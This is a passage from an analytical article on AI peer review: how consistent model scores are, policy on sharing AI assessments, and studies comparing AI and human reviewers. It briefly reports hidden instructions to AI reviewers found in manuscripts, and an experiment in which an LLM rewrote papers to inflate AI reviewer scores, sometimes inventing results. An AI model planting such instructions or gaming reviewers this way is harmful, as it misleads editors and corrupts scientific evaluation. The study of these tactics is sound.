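A more basic problem with the comparison is that human scores helped produce the decisions they predict, so they would do well even if the reviewers had judged badly. If an AI review correctly identified a fatal flaw and the area chair ignored it, that would count against the AI in the AUC. Area chairs also received the AI reviews but may have discounted the flagged ones. All the scores together predicted decisions best, with an AUC of 0.884, as one would expect if chairs used all of them. The gap therefore shows that AI scores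 had less influence on the outcome, were less accurate, or both. Telling these explanations apart requires a verdict on each paper that neither set of reviews influenced.

### One model, ten scores

If two reviewers ask the same model about the same paper, how closely their scores match depends partly on how consistent the model is. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (October 2026), using nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

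Voss calls this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. That is too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual score on 94.5% of runs would give ten identical scores for only about 57% of papers. Human reviewers are much less consistent with one another, since their scores for the same paper barely correlate.

Other tests show that consistency depends heavily on the model. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six models each reviewed ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores across the ten reviews was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An author whose reviewer used Gemini would have faced more than twice as much chance variation in the score.

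A reviewer's consistency is also a poor guide to its quality. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on 150 papers. One of them, Jev, changed its rating on a second reading in only about 5% of cases. But it rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. Ratings that favor almost every paper are easy to reproduce but give an area chair little help in choosing which papers to accept.

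Averaging a model's ratings over several runs can remove only the error that varies between runs, so it helps only up to a point. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had a model rate 230 papers from their abstracts and compared its ranking with a benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.396 with one rating per paper, 0.460 with the average of two and 0.482 with the average of five. Most of the disagreement left after five runs came from errors the model repeats every time and from any noise in the benchmark.

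An update to a popular model can also change the shared errors of all its reviews at once, whereas human reviewers change their standards one at a time. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which traces these changes between versions, recommends that anyone who deploys an AI reviewer keep track of the version and check that the acceptance threshold still suits it.

### Who should see the AI's assessment

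*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) models an editor's choice to show an AI assessment of a manuscript to both reviewers, one or neither. In the model, human reviews are valuable for what they add to the AI's assessment. Reading the assessment may help reviewers do better work, but if both read it, they may repeat the same mistakes, investigate the same questions and miss the same things. Giving it to only one reviewer can then be best, because the editor gets one AI-assisted review and one independent investigation.

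An example with invented numbers (not from Gans's model) shows how the best choice can change. Suppose the AI assessment identifies half of a paper's flaws, and a reviewer who hasn't seen it finds any given flaw 40% of the time. A reviewer who has seen it passes on its points and then searches for the flaws it missed, perhaps less thoroughly than the first reviewer, or perhaps more so. The table gives the share of flaws that reach the editor.

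| Chance that a reviewer who saw the assessment finds a flaw it missed | Neither sees it | One sees it | Both see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (stops looking) | 64% | 70% | 50% |
| 20% (looks less) | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| 40% (looks as before) | 64% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% (looks better) | 64% | 85% | 88% |

Showing the assessment to both reviewers is best only if it improves their own search for flaws. If it makes them stop looking, showing it to neither would be better than showing it to both. The numbers don't include false criticisms. Counting them would make sharing with both look worse, since two reviewers could copy the same one.

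The choice also depends on whether reviewers already use chatbots privately. The 64% figure is based on the assumption that reviewers without the assessment work alone, but ICML's experience with its ban shows that many don't. If both reviewers are already consulting chatbots that miss the same flaws, most of the independence that withholding the assessment was meant to protect is already lost. Gans finds that allowing sharing can then improve reviews, provided that it takes over some of the work reviewers were giving to their private tools. Even so, giving the assessment to one reviewer may be better than giving it to both or neither.

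Even if the assessment is delayed until both reviews are in, reviewers who know in advance that the AI will check the statistics may spend less time on them. That could be a sensible division of labour, or it could leave nobody checking what the AI overlooks.

Gans adds practical conditions, including whether reviewers will follow the policy, how much it costs to monitor them and whether the journal can protect confidentiality. Journals could compare policies without knowing which manuscripts are good, by randomly varying who receives the assessment and measuring how much the reviewers disagree. Less disagreement could mean that both reviewers became more accurate or that both copied the same error.

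### Authors who write for the model

Authors can't tailor a paper to reviewers they don't know, but they can test it on the model those reviewers are likely to use. This could start a feedback loop in which authors change their style or topics to get higher scores from models, conferences accept more of the changed papers, and developers train later models on them, strengthening the original preference. Each of these steps needs separate evidence.

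Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without doing more research. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM 60 ICLR papers with an AI review of each and told it to rewrite the papers for higher scores. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at about $0.25 per paper. Rewriting increased hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", by 78% and words of emphasis, such as "robust", by 45%. The researchers read five of the papers that had gained at least a point and found an experiment with made-up results in one and a theorem without a proof in another. Some of the increase may reflect clearer writing, but scores did not reliably fall when the model invented content.

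Authors may also adapt without meaning to. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, recent GPT models added qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. The newest, GPT-6-astra, sometimes withdrew the authors' claims altogether. Those withdrawals mostly corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. AI reviewers gave such rewrites higher scores, which fell when the researchers removed only the qualifications. In a small test, human readers found the rewrites harder to read. Simply asking the models to polish a paragraph did not produce the effect.

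Tricks that work on one AI reviewer may not work on another. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested two models that predict whether ICLR will accept a paper. They agreed fairly well about existing papers but hardly at all about which paragraph rewrites were improvements. A cheaper program that closely tracked one of the models on existing papers was no better than chance at choosing edits that would raise that model's score. The test allowed only small changes in presentation. Baumann and colleagues' model rewrote whole papers using a review, and the gains appeared with both GPT and Claude as reviewers. Substantial rewriting therefore seems to work on more AI reviewers than small edits do.

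Some evidence suggests that authors already write for AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. Those are deliberate attempts at manipulation, and it is harder to tell how many authors adjust their ordinary prose to influence AI reviewers. If many did, papers would probably start to sound alike. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting.

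No study appears to have shown that researchers are changing topics to please LLM reviewers. Changing topic can take years of work, while restyling a paper costs well under a dollar, so any shift in topics would probably come after changes in style. The mix of accepted topics could also shift without any author changing topic, as in the simulated panels that accepted more applied papers as the share of LLM reviewers grew.

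The evidence for the last link in the loop, from today's output to tomorrow's models, is experimental. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), researchers trained a reviewing model on AI-written reviews, then trained another the same way. The models' recommendations clustered around fewer ratings, and their reviews became more alike, both for the same paper and across papers. The experiment covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, and its measure of diversity may partly reflect style. It also tested only reviews, whereas the loop would also run through papers. The researchers do not consider this loss of diversity inevitable, and a system they trained on curated official reviews kept its judgements relatively diverse.

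Even if developers could filter out every AI-written review, the remaining human reviews would still be flawed. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that human reviews reflect inconsistent standards and reviewers' incentives, and that nobody has verified which reviews were right.

To show that the whole loop operates, researchers would have to trace particular papers or reviews into a later model's training text and then show that those texts changed the scores it gives. Outsiders can rarely do this, because developers seldom publish their training data.

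## Are AI reviews good enough that these risks do not matter?

Recent models often write better reviews than well-paid human experts, at least when the aim is to help authors improve a draft. The worries about skill, topics and diversity remain, because they concern what happens when thousands of reviews come from a few models, and nearly all the studies compare reviews one paper at a time.

### Claude against well-paid experts

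King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest case for AI reviewing in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives faculty members comments on drafts before journal submission. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid, read the whole anonymised manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

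The study covered all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had only the manuscript and the guidelines the human reviewers had followed. In the other, it also had web search and a custom prompt, which King and Worthington wrote before any judging and never adjusted to raise the scores.

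OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews of each paper, so that no model judged the work of its own developer. It ranked them overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and sources. GPT-5.5 made each comparison twice, with the order of the reviews swapped, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human review still never won when GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, each judged ten randomly chosen pairs. Together they picked the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

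The AI reviews also made fewer false claims about the papers. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that in the condition without web search, the manuscript contradicted 57 of 1,039 assessed claims in the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 of 956 in the human ones (15.9%). At seven or eight claims per review, if errors fell on claims at random, a little over a third of the AI reviews would contain at least one false claim, compared with about 70% of the human reviews.

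### Who judged the reviews

An AI judge may favor AI prose, and people rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra text adds nothing, as the NeurIPS padding experiment showed. King and Worthington checked for both. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage among reviews of similar length, and also when the human reviews were in the AI's style, so length and polish can't explain most of the result.

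Neither check rules out a preference for the same kinds of criticism across models. If Claude's reviews tend to ask for more robustness tests and GPT-5.5 rates such reviews highly, GPT-5.5 will prefer Claude's reviews however they are worded. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to the AI judge on these grounds, citing Baumann and colleagues' finding that models from different companies agreed with each other far more than human reviewers did. A judge from another company removes favouritism towards a model's own family, but not preferences that models from different companies share.

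The editors' choices are better evidence, though they come from only three people. A result of 26 or more out of 30 would happen by chance about once in 34,000 tries. But the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could see whether a review was specific and constructive, not whether it had missed the main problem. For the X-ray paper, they might prefer a clear review with six well-explained minor complaints to a blunt paragraph about the repeated patients.

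Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports further objections from readers of the appendix. The editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields, and an LLM devised the areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. The second objection doesn't affect the overall ranking, which did not depend on those areas. A more serious objection is that almost all the papers were quantitative, so the study provides little evidence about interview-based research, where LLM reviewers' preferences are most in doubt.

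King and Worthington disclosed that they helped create and run rapidPeer, but this conflict of interest gives little reason to distrust the result, since rapidPeer's reviewers did worse than Claude. Their evidence is strong that Claude's reviews contained fewer misreadings and looked better to readers who saw only the reviews. It is weaker on whether the reviews identified what mattered most.

### One AI review for every AAAI paper

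The largest real deployment of AI reviews was at AAAI, a major AI conference, where people who knew the papers judged the reviews. For the 2026 meeting, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

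Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires. In each, they rated statements about a single AI or human review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, and Biswas and colleagues singled out these differences.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
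| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The survey was voluntary, and committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly in general, because a bad review can get their paper rejected, the overall averages overstate the AI's advantage. That advantage was smaller among committee members than among authors.

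The labels may instead have lowered ratings. Livaudais and Iourovitski's *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance* reports a 2024 experiment in which raters who knew AI might be involved gave reviews an average of 3.0 out of 5, against 3.7 from raters who did not. The raters who knew marked down reviews in general, so it is uncertain how much a label on one review would lower its rating.

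Committee members saw the AI reviews as a supplement. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. This is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but people may not notice when an AI review has influenced them. Their situation also differs from that of a reviewer who starts from an AI draft.

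Heng Li notes that journals usually require authors to answer criticisms point by point, but AAAI did not require this for the AI's criticisms. Authors can forgive thirty minor comments more easily when they don't have to reply to them. The survey responses might have been somewhat less favorable if AI reviews had carried the same obligations as human ones.

### Scientists who rated single criticisms

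*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, by Kim and colleagues, is the study that best tests whether criticisms are right. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and well evidenced, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. GPT-5.2's lead is impressive because choosing the best of up to three people after the fact favours the human side. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human.

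The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Their format helped, because each AI criticism came with quoted passages and comments on them, while human reviewers write paragraphs and seldom quote. The better evidence still helps authors check a criticism faster.

The comparison also favoured short lists. The researchers limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reviewers averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. If the combined score is roughly the share of good criticisms, GPT-5.2 gave two or three good criticisms per paper. A top-rated human who wrote as much as the average reviewer would have given about four, along with more weak ones. A busy editor might prefer the shorter list, while an author who wants to know every serious problem might prefer the longer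 one.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, so AI reviewers do add something. But their criticisms overlapped with one another more often than humans' did, in 21% of comparisons between two AI reviewers against 3% between two humans. The 3% doesn't mean that people almost never agree, because on a separate measure, the share of one reviewer's points that another also raised, human reviewers scored 25.8%. The limit of five may have increased the AI overlap by pushing each model towards the most prominent flaws.

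Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms arose because they had a limited grasp of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor problems. AAAI's respondents also complained that AI reviewers exaggerated minor problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers but not replace them.

### Errors that researchers planted

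Tests with planted errors don't need anyone to judge the quality of a review, because the researchers know which errors are there. Human reviewers do badly on them. Brian and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clinical papers containing 14 types of methodological error. Some papers came from an older study with 607 human reviewers, and others from trials published in 2026, which the models were less likely to have memorised. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report, gives detection rates of 53% to 99% for the models and about 27% for humans. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 99% of the serious errors. Two other Anthropic models graded the answers, but they followed a fixed key and were not told which reviewer had written each answer, so there was little room for favouritism.

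Journals normally use several reviewers. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find about 61%, which is better than the weakest model in the test but far behind the best. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

Given these results, a current model with the full appendix would probably find the flaw in the X-ray paper, because having the same patients in the training and test sets is a standard methodological error. A reviewer who relied on such a model might do better on that paper than one who worked alone.

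However, a detection rate doesn't account for false alarms, so a reviewer could score well by listing every conceivable problem. Tests with planted errors also cover only flaws with a clear answer, not matters of judgement such as whether an experiment was worth doing or whether a result changes what a field believes. Heng Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks the task has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

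Test results depend on the reviewing system as well as the model. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers and found that their multi-stage system detected far more of them than a system that used a simple prompt. A reviewer who pastes a PDF into a chatbot may therefore get a much weaker review than these studies suggest.

### Journals that reached different answers

Journal comparisons of AI and human reviews conflict, largely because they measure different things. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement. At a cardiology journal, Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who wrote each review. The editors rated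 Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because an AI review can be better organised and more constructive than a human one while covering a narrower range of points.

A third comparison is still in progress at the BMJ. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* (Alahdab, Franco and colleagues) reports early data from 25 AI reviews and 10 human ones. The AI reviews scored higher on three of eight items, including identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 versus 2.70 out of 5). But the 35 reviews covered only five submissions and one editor rated them all, so the gap could change considerably once the planned 200 submissions are included.

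Heng Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the AAAI survey. The conflict could be due to differences in field, reviewing system, or what authors had to do with the reviews.

Some older evidence for AI reviewers used an easier test. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) recounts that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments did with each other. Two people often notice different things, so this level of overlap is not difficult to match. Overlap also can't show whether an AI is better than people, since a reviewer who found flaws that everyone else had missed would score poorly.

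### What a better review leaves open

King and Worthington say they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or "the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing". These omissions matter more than any flaw in the judging, because the worries about skill, topics and diversity concern collective consequences.

Reviewing skill would still matter even if AI reviews were better than human ones, because someone has to decide what to do with them. Turner finds King and Worthington's results persuasive about feedback to authors but still wants an accountable person to decide whether to publish. That person has to tell a fatal flaw from a trivial one, which is where AI reviewers seem weakest. If AI wrote the reviews, people would still have to do this part of the job, which is the hardest, with much less of the practice that teaches it.

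Better reviews may also make over-reliance more likely. At the error rate in King and Worthington's audit, a reviewer who checked every claim in an AI review would find about one false claim in every 18, and many people would probably stop checking. That may be reasonable for a single paper, but it also removes work that exercises the reviewer's judgement.

One of King and Worthington's policy ideas is for a journal to publish an official prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with the paper, along with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Editors would call in human reviewers mainly for hard cases. This could reduce the workload of the early-career researchers who, as Verma notes, do much of the reviewing, but they would have fewer papers on which to learn reviewing. Authors would also know exactly which model would review their papers and could tailor their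 writing to it.

The result has even less bearing on topic bias, because King and Worthington compared two reviews of the same paper, which cancels out any difference between topics. Claude could write the better review of every paper in the sample and still be harsher on surveys than on laboratory work. The AI reviews in the AAAI pilot contained no scores, so they can't be used to detect a topic preference in scoring either.

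*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even a tool that only tells reviewers which checks a paper has passed, without scoring it, will encourage more work of the kind that passes. Authors may put effort into displaying rigour instead of improving their theory or doing exploratory work. The paper infers this effect from incentives and does not measure it, but the argument applies even if the tool makes no mistakes.

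The Nature-family study offers the most relevant evidence on diversity. GPT-5.2 got higher quality ratings than the best human reviewer of each paper, but a second AI reviewer would contribute fewer new points than a second human would. An AI review could therefore be more useful than a human one as a paper's first review but less useful as its third.

### A fair comparison with human reviewers

Human reviewers are also noisy and biased, and critics of AI reviewing sometimes compare it with a standard no conference meets. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, one rejected about half of what the other accepted. Showing reviewers a Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper more than halved the share who recommended rejecting it. A venue that refused AI reviews because they contain errors and bias would have to refuse most human reviews too.

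This reply is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one for replacing human reviewers, because a reviewer can be more accurate on every kind of paper and still distort what gets published. An AI that scores papers about failures 0.4 points too low could still score a typical one more accurately than a panel of four people. But the panel's errors would mostly cancel out across many papers, while the AI's would keep some of those papers from being published.

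Human reviewers can share a preference too. If they all marked down papers about failures by 0.5 points, the AI's scores would be fairer. To show this, audits need to apply the same test to human and AI reviewers. For example, they could give both the same papers under the same invented names, or ask both to score papers on different topics that independent experts consider equally good.

A fair study of quality would likewise compare what a venue has now with what it might adopt. About a fifth of ICLR's reviews are already AI-generated, so its current system is not purely human, and the alternative to an official AI review is often a private chatbot with a worse prompt. The study should compare whole panels, such as three people, three AI reviews, or two people and one AI review. Experts who have read the papers should judge the reviews without knowing which panel they came from, and count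 the serious flaws each panel found as well as its false criticisms. Overlap among the AI reviews would then lower the AI panel's total, and points that only an AI noticed would raise the mixed panel's total.
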